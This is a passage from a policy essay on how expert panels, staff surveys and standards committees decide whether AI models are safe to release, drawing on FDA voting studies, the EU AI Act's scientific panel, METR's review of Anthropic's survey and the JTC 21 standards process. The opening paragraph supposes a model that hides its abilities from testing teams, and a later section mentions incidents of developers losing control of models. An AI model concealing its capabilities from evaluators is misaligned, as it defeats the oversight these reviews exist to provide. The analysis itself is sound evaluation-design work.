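The money would be better spent on a second source of evidence. If two testing teams worked separately and each misled its readers one time in five, both would do so only one time in 25. The developer could also let some reviewers test the model themselves. Neither measure makes the evidence fully independent, since a model that hides its abilities from one team may also hide them from the other.

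### Following earlier voters

Voting in turn can also lead to what economists call herding, in which later reviewers put aside their own opinion because they conclude that earlier ones know something they do not.

Herding can distort the size of a majority more than it changes which side wins. Suppose the five reviewers vote in order, and the last three copy the first two whenever those two agree. The majority would still catch 82% of dangerous models, compared with 84% if all five voted independently. But the vote on a dangerous model would be unanimous 58% of the time, compared with 17% under independent voting. Anyone who read a 5–0 result as five separate confirmations would be misled, because it might reflect only two opinions.

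Most of the evidence on expert panels comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees hold non-binding votes on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) describes how members voted aloud and in turn until July 2007. In August the FDA introduced simultaneous voting, first by a show of hands and within months electronically. The change allows researchers to compare the two methods on real decisions.

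Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Votes were unanimous on 48% of the questions when members voted in turn, and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. Some drugs are easy to judge, so agreement alone does not prove herding. Newham and Midjord therefore used the simultaneous votes as a baseline in a statistical model that separated herding from members' caution and the accuracy of their information. They estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, which the member would have cast the other way without seeing the earlier ones.

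Committee members seem to have found voting in turn awkward. When a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the chairman called first on Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular members (an estimated 55% versus 38%). A panel that a developer assembles to review a single AI model would consist mostly of newcomers. Newham and Midjord also found that sequential voting performs especially badly when members have imprecise information, as they usually do in AI safety testing.

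Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, based on transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016. They too found that unanimity fell, from about 45% of questions to 26%, but attribute most of the fall to better discussion. A member who will not see anyone else's vote has more reason to ask questions beforehand. After the change, members asked one another more questions, shared speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of subjects. Once Chan and Markou accounted for this wider range, the remaining effect of the voting method was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

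They also found that producers or regulators later withdrew six of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that committees recommended and the FDA approved before the change, compared with five of the 145 (3.4%) recommended and approved after it. Among drugs that initially carried no boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety notice, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to six of 68. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become stricter.

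The evidence that simultaneous voting makes drugs safer is encouraging but not conclusive, and it is weaker than the evidence that such voting improves discussion. There were only eleven withdrawals, and the newer drugs had spent less time on the market. When Chan and Markou allowed for this difference, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. All the committees also changed their method at once, so there was no unchanged group for comparison.

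The order in which panel members speak can matter even when they vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005, found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at the same time. Early speakers may have shaped the majority's opinion during the discussion, as the pattern does not look like late voters copying early ones. A panel could reduce this effect by asking each member for a written opinion before anyone speaks.

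An AI developer could easily hide experts' votes until everyone has voted and then make them public, as the FDA does with its committees. Members vote at the same time, then state their votes and reasons on the record. The FDA considers secret ballots generally inappropriate for these committees because the public should know which expert holds which opinion.

### Voting against one's own judgement

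A reviewer may also knowingly vote against their own reading of the evidence, without any wish to deceive. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed how this can happen on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a rational juror considers only that case. A juror with doubts may then reason that so many colleagues are unlikely to be wrong, and vote to convict too.

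The same reasoning applies to a panel that must be unanimous to pass an AI model. Suppose that dangerous and safe models are equally common, and that one reviewer has found signs of danger. On that evidence alone, the odds of danger are 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5 to 1. But that reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other four have judged the model safe. Each of those verdicts multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The odds are then 3.5 × 0.375<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.07 to 1, a 6% chance of danger. A reviewer who regards the two errors as equally bad would therefore vote to pass the model.

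If every reviewer reasoned this way, nobody would flag anything and a vote to pass would no longer be evidence of safety. Reviewers who find signs of danger therefore settle on flagging the model about 49% of the time. The panel then catches 87% of dangerous models instead of 99.8%, and blocks 40% of safe ones instead of 67%. A larger panel does worse. With 11 strategic reviewers, the unanimity rule misses about 15% of dangerous models, roughly twice as many as the same 11 would miss if they voted honestly under majority rule.

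The result depends heavily on how much worse the reviewers consider a false pass than a false alarm. In the panel of five, a reviewer who considers a false pass more than about 14 times as bad would still flag the model at a 6% chance of danger. Many reviewers would presumably take that view of catastrophic risks, so the problem might not arise there.

People do vote strategically to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey asked groups of three or six participants to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar stood for guilt and the other for innocence. Each participant privately saw one ball, whose colour pointed to the correct jar 70% of the time. When a guilty verdict required unanimity, between a third and a half of the participants whose ball suggested innocence voted to convict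 anyway.

The groups nevertheless made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. In some sessions the participants held a non-binding poll before voting, which let them share what they had seen. Real reviewers can share much more, since they can discuss the evidence at length. Strategic voting therefore seems a smaller danger than herding for a panel whose members talk to one another and share the same aim.

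Members may not share the same aim if they also care about their own records. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* examines members who want both the committee's decision and their own vote to be correct, using the FDA's committees as its main example. In a large committee, one vote rarely decides the outcome, so members can easily care more about their own records than about the result. An expert who expects more blame for passing a dangerous model than for blocking a safe one may flag models too readily. Publishing individual votes helps the public hold experts to account, but it would also strengthen this motive.

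### Majorities that contradict each other

A panel often has to vote on several related questions, and the majority answers can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose a model passes only if its testing was adequate and its score is below the threshold. Reviewers can disagree about the score as well as the testing, for instance because they count refusals differently. Three reviewers might judge as follows.

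| | Testing was adequate | Score is below the line | Model should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions for a pass, but a majority also rejects the pass itself. The model passes if the panel votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from them, but fails if the panel votes only on the conclusion, so whoever writes the agenda can decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

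*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, proves that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. A panel has to give up one of those requirements, for example by treating the conditions as more basic than the conclusion.

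The problem gets worse as the number of conditions grows. A developer's argument that its safeguards are sufficient might rest on five claims, such as that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a monitor catches the ones it answers, and that nobody can steal the model. If each of five reviewers rejects a different claim, a majority of four to one accepts every claim. Voting on the claims separately would then pass the model, even though all five reviewers believe the argument fails.

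Voting on the conclusion is therefore the more cautious method when a pass requires every condition to hold. However, the panel may be unable to give the developer an agreed reason for blocking the model. It can make up for this by also publishing the votes on each condition. The panel should decide which vote counts before seeing the results, for the same reason that a developer should fix a numerical threshold before the test.

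### Pooling judgements instead of counting votes

Much of this trouble comes from reducing each expert's opinion to yes or no. Suppose that three reviewers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 40% and two put it at 95%. If each reviewer votes to fail the model only when their estimate is above 50%, the model passes by three votes to two, even though the average estimate is 62% and the three who passed it also see a substantial chance of danger.

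The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, collects experts' estimates without a conventional meeting. Each expert first gives an estimate and the reasons for it in private. An organiser then circulates a summary of the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually takes the median as the group's answer. Other methods keep the private estimates but add an open discussion between rounds, or give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

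These methods address several of the failures. Everyone answers before seeing another answer, so nobody can follow the first speaker. Anonymity lets experts change position without embarrassment and makes it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. Experts also have less reason to vote strategically, since every estimate can shift the group's answer a little. If they estimate a single quantity, the chance that a model is dangerous, they avoid majorities that contradict each other, although they still have to agree on what "dangerous" means.

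In their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight comparisons and less accurate in one. Delphi groups also usually beat a simple average of separate opinions. The evidence is favourable, but many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, which is very different from forecasting what an unfamiliar AI model will enable people to do.

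The Delphi method cannot correct for evidence that misleads every expert. Experts who read the same flawed report will converge on the same wrong estimate, and may grow more confident as they see others agree. Experts can also move towards the median estimate just because it is the median. An organiser can check for this by asking each expert who changed their estimate which argument persuaded them.

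Even with a pooled estimate, someone still has to decide whether a 62% chance of danger, or a 5% chance, is too high. The best arrangement for the invented case is probably to have the reviewers write down their estimates and reasons, discuss them, estimate again in private, and then apply a cutoff that the developer chose beforehand. This follows the lesson Chan and Markou draw from the FDA, which is to share information freely but withhold judgements until everyone has voted.

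### The EU's scientific panel

In the EU, a formal expert vote can trigger official action on an AI model. The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

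The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires "at least a simple majority of the members" to issue an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had recommended a simple majority. Smaller steps need less support. Three members can ask the chair to seek a public hearing, and a third of the members, or 20, can authorise a request for information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse the request. This arrangement makes good sense because it lets a minority investigate a concern before it has to persuade a majority.

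The rule counts all members, not just those who vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. Suppose each member had the skills of the reviewers in the invented case and judged independently. If all 60 voted, a dangerous model would almost certainly get the 31 votes needed for an alert. If only 40 voted, it would get 28 on average, and the chance of an alert would fall to about 20%. The panel's own rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, absences would make an alert more likely.

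Members also have unequal access to evidence. When the AI Office obtains confidential documents at the panel's request, it may show them only to the member leading that task and the contributors, normally three people in all. If an alert depended on those documents, most of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust colleagues who had seen them, so the vote would add much less assurance than its size suggests.

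The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year renewable terms and may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have one to three members, provided that it has qualified applicants and the panel still covers the necessary fields. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

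Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the national quotas before the appointments in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He doubted that every small country had an expert in the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to choose specialists with experience of testing them. His worry concerns Condorcet's condition that each voter be better than chance. A broad panel is useful for advising on social harms, but when it votes on a question about virology, most of the majority may know little about the subject.

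The panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission had reported no qualified alert by 25 November. Even an alert would not be a vote on release, because the evaluation it can trigger happens only after a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out.

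### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has used a more informal poll to help decide whether a model can automate AI research. Its published assessment of Claude Opus 4 and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* both include a staff survey. The survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was especially important because the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes that survey as the main basis for Anthropic's finding.

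The key question for the sixteen employees who took part was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Asking them makes sense because they know the job and can watch the model do parts of it. A benchmark cannot easily measure whether a system notices a bad research plan or asks for help at the right time.

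Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's summary is more accurate. It says that after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one of the five gave no direct answer.

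METR's most serious criticism is that someone who thought the chance of replacement was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would both have chosen the lowest answer option. Sixteen people who each believed there was a 40% chance would therefore have produced a unanimous result in favour of passing the model. The survey could show only that staff thought replacement less likely than not, whereas Anthropic needed to establish that they thought it very unlikely.

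The follow-up created another problem, because Anthropic questioned only those whose answers suggested higher risk. METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them. But even gentle questioning can have a large effect if only one side is questioned. In the invented case, suppose that half the reviewers who flag a dangerous model withdraw their flags when the developer contacts them. A majority vote of the five would then catch only 24% of dangerous models, down from 84%.

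METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low estimates, because the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR doubted that employees could accurately judge the effect of AI on their own work. It also doubted that they could estimate the full ability of a model they had used only briefly.

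METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Most of these faults are easy to correct. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage. Anthropic could also follow up with every respondent, including those who saw no danger, and publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. It could set a counting rule in advance, too. The original 11 to 5 result would have passed the model under a majority rule, but if any one person could block it, the model would have failed and Anthropic would have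 had to explain why it was overruling five of its own researchers.

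## The case for consensus, as standards bodies practise it

In a vote, the majority can defeat an objection without answering it. Suppose one of the five reviewers in the invented case objects that the testers gave the model poor tools, but the other four are reassured that it solved only 45 tasks and outvote the objector. The model passes and nobody checks the tools. If the five needed consensus, they would first have to address the objection, perhaps by rerunning the 55 failed tasks with better tools. If the model then solved eight more, its score would be 53, above the developer's threshold of 50, and the other four would have good reason to change their minds.

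Standards bodies have more experience of deciding by consensus than anyone else. They write technical rules for products from lifts to wireless networks, and their rules of procedure set out in detail how a committee reaches agreement.

### How the rulebooks work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define consensus in their shared rulebook as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The group must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

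An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone states it at a minuted meeting and an important part of an affected interest maintains it. The committee's leaders decide case by case whether an objection qualifies. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they may carry on, and the objectors can appeal. This kind of consensus therefore depends on a designated decision-maker, the chair, who judges whether it exists. A chair who is in doubt may accept a two-thirds majority of the participating national members.

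The draft then goes to a ballot of national standards bodies. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 22 for and 8 against. The draft has 73% support but fails because 27% are against. If two of the eight submitted no technical comments, only 28 votes count, the share against falls to 21%, and the draft passes.

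In Europe, CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN covers most other fields. Their members are national standards bodies, and the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026) call for "every effort" to reach unanimity before a vote. When the European Commission has requested a standard, both organisations count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a core group, broadly the members from the EU and the European Economic Area. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces this double count to a 2022 EU regulation. If the two results differ and discussion does not settle the matter, the core group's result stands. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so in CEN they could block a requested standard with the help of one medium-sized country.

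The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include Wi-Fi, requires at least 75% of the balloting group to return a ballot and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no to approve. If 75 people in a group of 100 vote and none abstains, 57 approvals are enough to meet both thresholds. A review committee must then agree that the ballot and the participants' statements show consensus, according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*.

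The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols, avoids formal votes in its working groups. Chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for the option they prefer, which gives a rough sense of opinion without a count. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group reaches "rough consensus" when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every one. An unanswered technical objection from five people may therefore prevent rough consensus, even with a hundred people in favour. Five supporters may also prevail over a hundred opponents if the group has already answered all their objections. A company therefore gains little by filling the room with its employees, but the process depends heavily on the chair's fairness.

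| Body | Treatment of objections | How the decision is made |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition but can proceed over it | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | Members try for unanimity first | 55% of votes in favour, from countries with 65% of the voting countries' population |
| CENELEC | Members try for unanimity first | A simple majority, and 71% of votes weighted by country |
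| IEEE | Drafters respond, and voters see unresolved objections | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% approval |
| IETF | The group must answer an objection but need not accept it | The chair judges whether there is rough consensus |

### Agreeing on the test

Most of these bodies combine consensus with a vote. They write rules for whole classes of products and usually leave it to a manufacturer, a testing laboratory or a regulator to decide whether a particular product passes.

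The timetable alone would make it hard to use standards bodies' full procedure on a single frontier model. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a draft that goes through every stage spends at least eight weeks in committee consultation, 12 weeks in a first ballot and six in a second. That adds up to half a year, not counting the time needed to deal with comments. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical finding on the model.

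Consensus is much better suited to questions that a tester should settle in advance, such as how to count refusals, which OpenAI and SecureBio currently treat differently. Choosing a convention would not expose any company's secrets, and every developer would benefit from knowing that its competitors used the same one. A committee could also agree on how much elicitation a tester must attempt and who may see the tasks.

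The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists ongoing ISO/IEC work on a technical specification for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. ISO and IEC use technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, or when a committee cannot resolve every issue in time for a full standard. Such specifications are a sensible default for AI testing, since a committee can publish the parts it agrees on and revise them later.

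### What agreement is worth

The best argument for consensus is that it makes people deal with objections while the rule can still be changed. A test engineer may know that a proposed set of tasks has leaked, and a biosecurity specialist may know that it omits the hardest step in making a weapon. ISO and IEC require committees to respond to all comments, so even a specialist with no allies gets an answer, whereas in a vote the same specialist might be outvoted 29 to 1.

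Companies are also more likely to follow a rule if they helped write it and had their objections answered, which matters because standards are usually voluntary. A developer that thinks a test is arbitrary can do the minimum needed to pass it, or dispute every result. After debating the test for a year and accepting it, a developer will find it harder to call the test unfair when a model fails.

A high bar for agreement also stops a narrow majority from imposing a weak test. Suppose 16 of 30 national bodies favour a test with poor elicitation, perhaps because their own companies would pass it. They would succeed under a simple majority rule, but under the ISO/IEC rules they would need to persuade at least seven more. The same bar would stop 16 bodies from imposing a strict test.

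The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of two United Nations agencies. After years of argument, its members failed to reach consensus on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, and a simple majority decided instead. An international expert committee had proposed limits it considered safe for residues in meat. The EU and China, which banned the drug, opposed any limit that would legitimise its use. The European Food Safety Authority had pointed out in 2009 that the main human study involved only six volunteers.

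Codex rules allow a vote on a standard only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. In July 2012 the members adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 50.7% of the votes were in favour, which would not have been enough to pass the proposal under the rules of ISO, CEN or IEEE.

The EU and China kept their bans, and the vote did not make opponents trust the limits. It did give exporting countries an argument in trade disputes, because World Trade Organization rules presume that national food measures are lawful if they follow Codex standards, and countries with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically.

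Supporters of the vote reasonably reply that much of the opposition concerned animal welfare and consumers' preferences, so those countries might never have agreed to any limit, however good the evidence on residues. If consensus had been compulsory, they could have blocked a standard indefinitely. The vote was a defensible way to end the deadlock, but it was poorly suited to creating a standard that everyone would use. An international test for dangerous AI capabilities would face the same difficulty, because it would be useful mainly if governments accepted one another's results.

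### Europe's AI standards committee

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to develop AI standards. Its most important task is to write standards for the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The committee's work is a good test of whether a large consensus process can keep up with AI, although these standards do not cover the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

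In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how such standards acquire legal force. The Commission requests a standard, the committee writes it, and the Commission reviews it and, if it accepts it, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, although the committee never examines the company's product.

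The Commission first requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that date. Slides circulated in the Council of the EU in 2025 projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, although the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. ETUC reported that the committee was still waiting in November 2025 for working drafts on bias and dataset quality.

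In mid-October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards, which oversee the whole programme, adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. National bodies would still vote at the public enquiry stage, but if that vote was positive, the standard could skip the second, formal vote. The target for publication was the last quarter of 2026.

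The leaders of several projects writing the standards asked the boards to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that drafters warned the shortcut was likely to do serious harm. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took these concerns into account.

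CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a temporary measure that kept the public enquiry open to everyone. This is a fair point, since a draft would still need the support of a large majority of countries. It is more troubling that, if a standard skipped the formal vote, the committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A serious mistake found during the enquiry could therefore be published and remain until the revision. The Commission's review might catch the mistake, but one of the main benefits of consensus is that objections get an answer before the rule takes effect.

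The shortcut had produced little by late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that in November the Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers companies' quality management systems. This was more than three years after the first request. The working group had agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that approved the shortcut, so the experts had already reached consensus on it by the ordinary route.

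The risk management standard took longer. The working group finalised its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). A fact sheet on Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as published, but risk management and the first part of the trustworthiness standard as still under development. These subjects may be harder, and the work might have taken even longer without the shortcut.

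Meanwhile, an EU regulation amending the AI Act came into force in July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

### How much of the delay is due to consensus

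Commission officials told the committee that the main cause of the delay was a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). According to the slides circulated in the Council, many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard, and the standards were the first of their kind. Majority voting would not have solved these problems, so the need for agreement does not explain the whole delay.

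But consensus slowed the work. The slides acknowledge that including everyone's views takes time. ETUC's November newsletter reports that the risk management group had finished with requests to reconsider the definitions and the requirements for a risk management system, but was still working through requests about the process itself. A chair or a majority could have settled those questions sooner, with a greater risk of settling them wrongly.

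Even a well-run consensus process would probably be too slow to set particular scores or tasks for frontier AI. OpenAI had to replace a saturated hacking test while it was assessing Astra, and a committee that needs two years to agree on a test could easily approve one that every new model already passes. A committee would do better to agree on lasting principles, such as how to count refusals and keep tasks secret, and let a smaller technical body update the tasks and scores.

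### A code drafted by appointed chairs

The EU took a faster route for general-purpose models. The AI Act provides for a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet their obligations. In 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, led a working group on reducing technical risks. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation, including developers, academics and civil society groups.

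The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, then two more by March 2025, and collected comments on each. They decided which objections to accept without holding a vote or needing general agreement. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The process took less than a year, compared with more than three years from the Commission's first request to the first cited JTC 21 standard.

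The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, which has to write detailed technical requirements for thousands of very different systems, whereas the code contains commitments for a small number of companies. The code's drafters also had less need for everyone's agreement, because developers could refuse to sign.

Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, so a process without consensus still won the support of most leading Western developers. But signing is a weaker form of acceptance than agreement in a committee. A company may think parts of the code are mistaken and still sign because it expects the regulator to treat it more leniently.

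Appointing chairs does not remove the problem of influence either. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had received their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far less access. There was good reason to consult the developers, who knew the most about how the rules would work in practice. But when a few people draft the rules, outsiders need to know whom they met and what changed afterwards, while in a consensus committee an objector at least has the right to an answer.

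### Vague wording

Critics also often say that consensus produces vague rules. If a committee cannot agree on a limit, it can ask companies to set an "appropriate" one, which each side can accept.

There is some evidence of this in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its draft standards for the Commission. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Under their checklist, standards should have wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can reproduce. The order of the work also fits the charge, because it is easier to agree that a company must have a procedure than to agree on the results it must achieve. The committee finished a standard on quality management first, while the drafts on accuracy, robustness and bias took longer.

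Agreed wording can also hide a disagreement about aims. ISO and IEC had already published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the Commission considered whether companies could use it to comply with the AI Act's rules on quality management. It concluded that they could not, because the standard and the Act were based on fundamentally different ideas of risk and had different objectives.

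However, rules written without consensus are often just as vague. OpenAI adopted "meaningful counterfactual assistance" as its test for biological danger without needing a committee's agreement. The appointed chairs of the EU code had to satisfy only themselves and the AI Office, but they still left developers to define their own tiers of risk. Rules in frontier AI are probably vague mainly because nobody yet knows which scores correspond to which dangers.

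Consensus can make this worse by giving each participant a reason to leave out the difficult part. An independent check before adoption is a good remedy. A reviewer could ask two testing laboratories to apply the draft to the same model. If their findings differed, the committee would know that the wording it had agreed on did not yet specify a single test.

### Who gains from a deadlock

Consensus under the standards bodies' rules does not give every participant a veto, though critics also worry that it does. ISO and IEC state that a sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and an IETF chair can declare rough consensus over any number of objections that the group has answered. A unanimity rule would give every participant a veto, with the problems described in the case for a vote of experts.

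A minority can still block a standard if it is large enough, and it can slow one down by reopening settled questions. This matters more when companies can sell their products freely until a standard exists, because those that expect a strict one gain from every month of delay. Companies had this incentive while JTC 21 was writing its standards, which were late and contributed to a 16-month postponement of the rules for most high-risk systems. The committee's published record contains no evidence that any company stalled deliberately.

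The EU responded by setting fixed dates. Legal 500 points out that the amended Act does not tie the start of the rules to the publication of standards, so further delay in the committee will not automatically give companies more time. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

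The same approach would suit tests for dangerous capabilities. A government could give a committee 12 months to agree on a test, and appoint an official to write one if the committee failed. Participants would then have to compare the test they might agree on with the one the official might write. Developers would have less reason to stall, and so would campaigners who want a stricter test.

### Who can afford to attend

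Consensus depends on who takes part. Meetings can continue for years, and a large company can pay several experts to attend them all, while a small charity may struggle to send one. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. It also argued that the public should know which organisations the experts work for.

The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

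That reply is only partly convincing. The Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. An "independent" expert might consult for large technology companies. A count of experts is also weak evidence of who does most of the drafting or attends the decisive meetings.

Public money helps to some extent. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that agreed unanimously on the quality management draft. The environmental organisation mostly seems to monitor the AI work without taking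 an active part. A Commission evaluation found that the length and cost of the process were among the main obstacles for these groups.

Speed and fairness therefore do not always conflict. A shorter process would be cheaper to attend. But the 2025 shortcut tried to save time by giving the drafting to people who were already active, and they are more likely to have employers who could pay for them to take part. Paying independent specialists to join the drafting group would have dealt with both the unfairness and the shortage of expertise that the Commission blamed for the delay.

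Secrecy makes it hard to judge how serious the imbalance is. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The public cannot see the agendas or minutes of the committee and its working groups. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these significant issues because the finished standards become part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

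Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press for more openness and suggested how. A committee writing AI safety tests should at least publish each participant's employer and funding, every serious objection, and its answer to each objection. It could also name the people who agreed to a dangerous-capability test, even though some details of the test would have to stay secret.

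## One accountable person inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic give the release decision to designated decision-makers because a consensus committee can take months to settle a question that a company has to answer in days.

### What one person can do that a committee cannot

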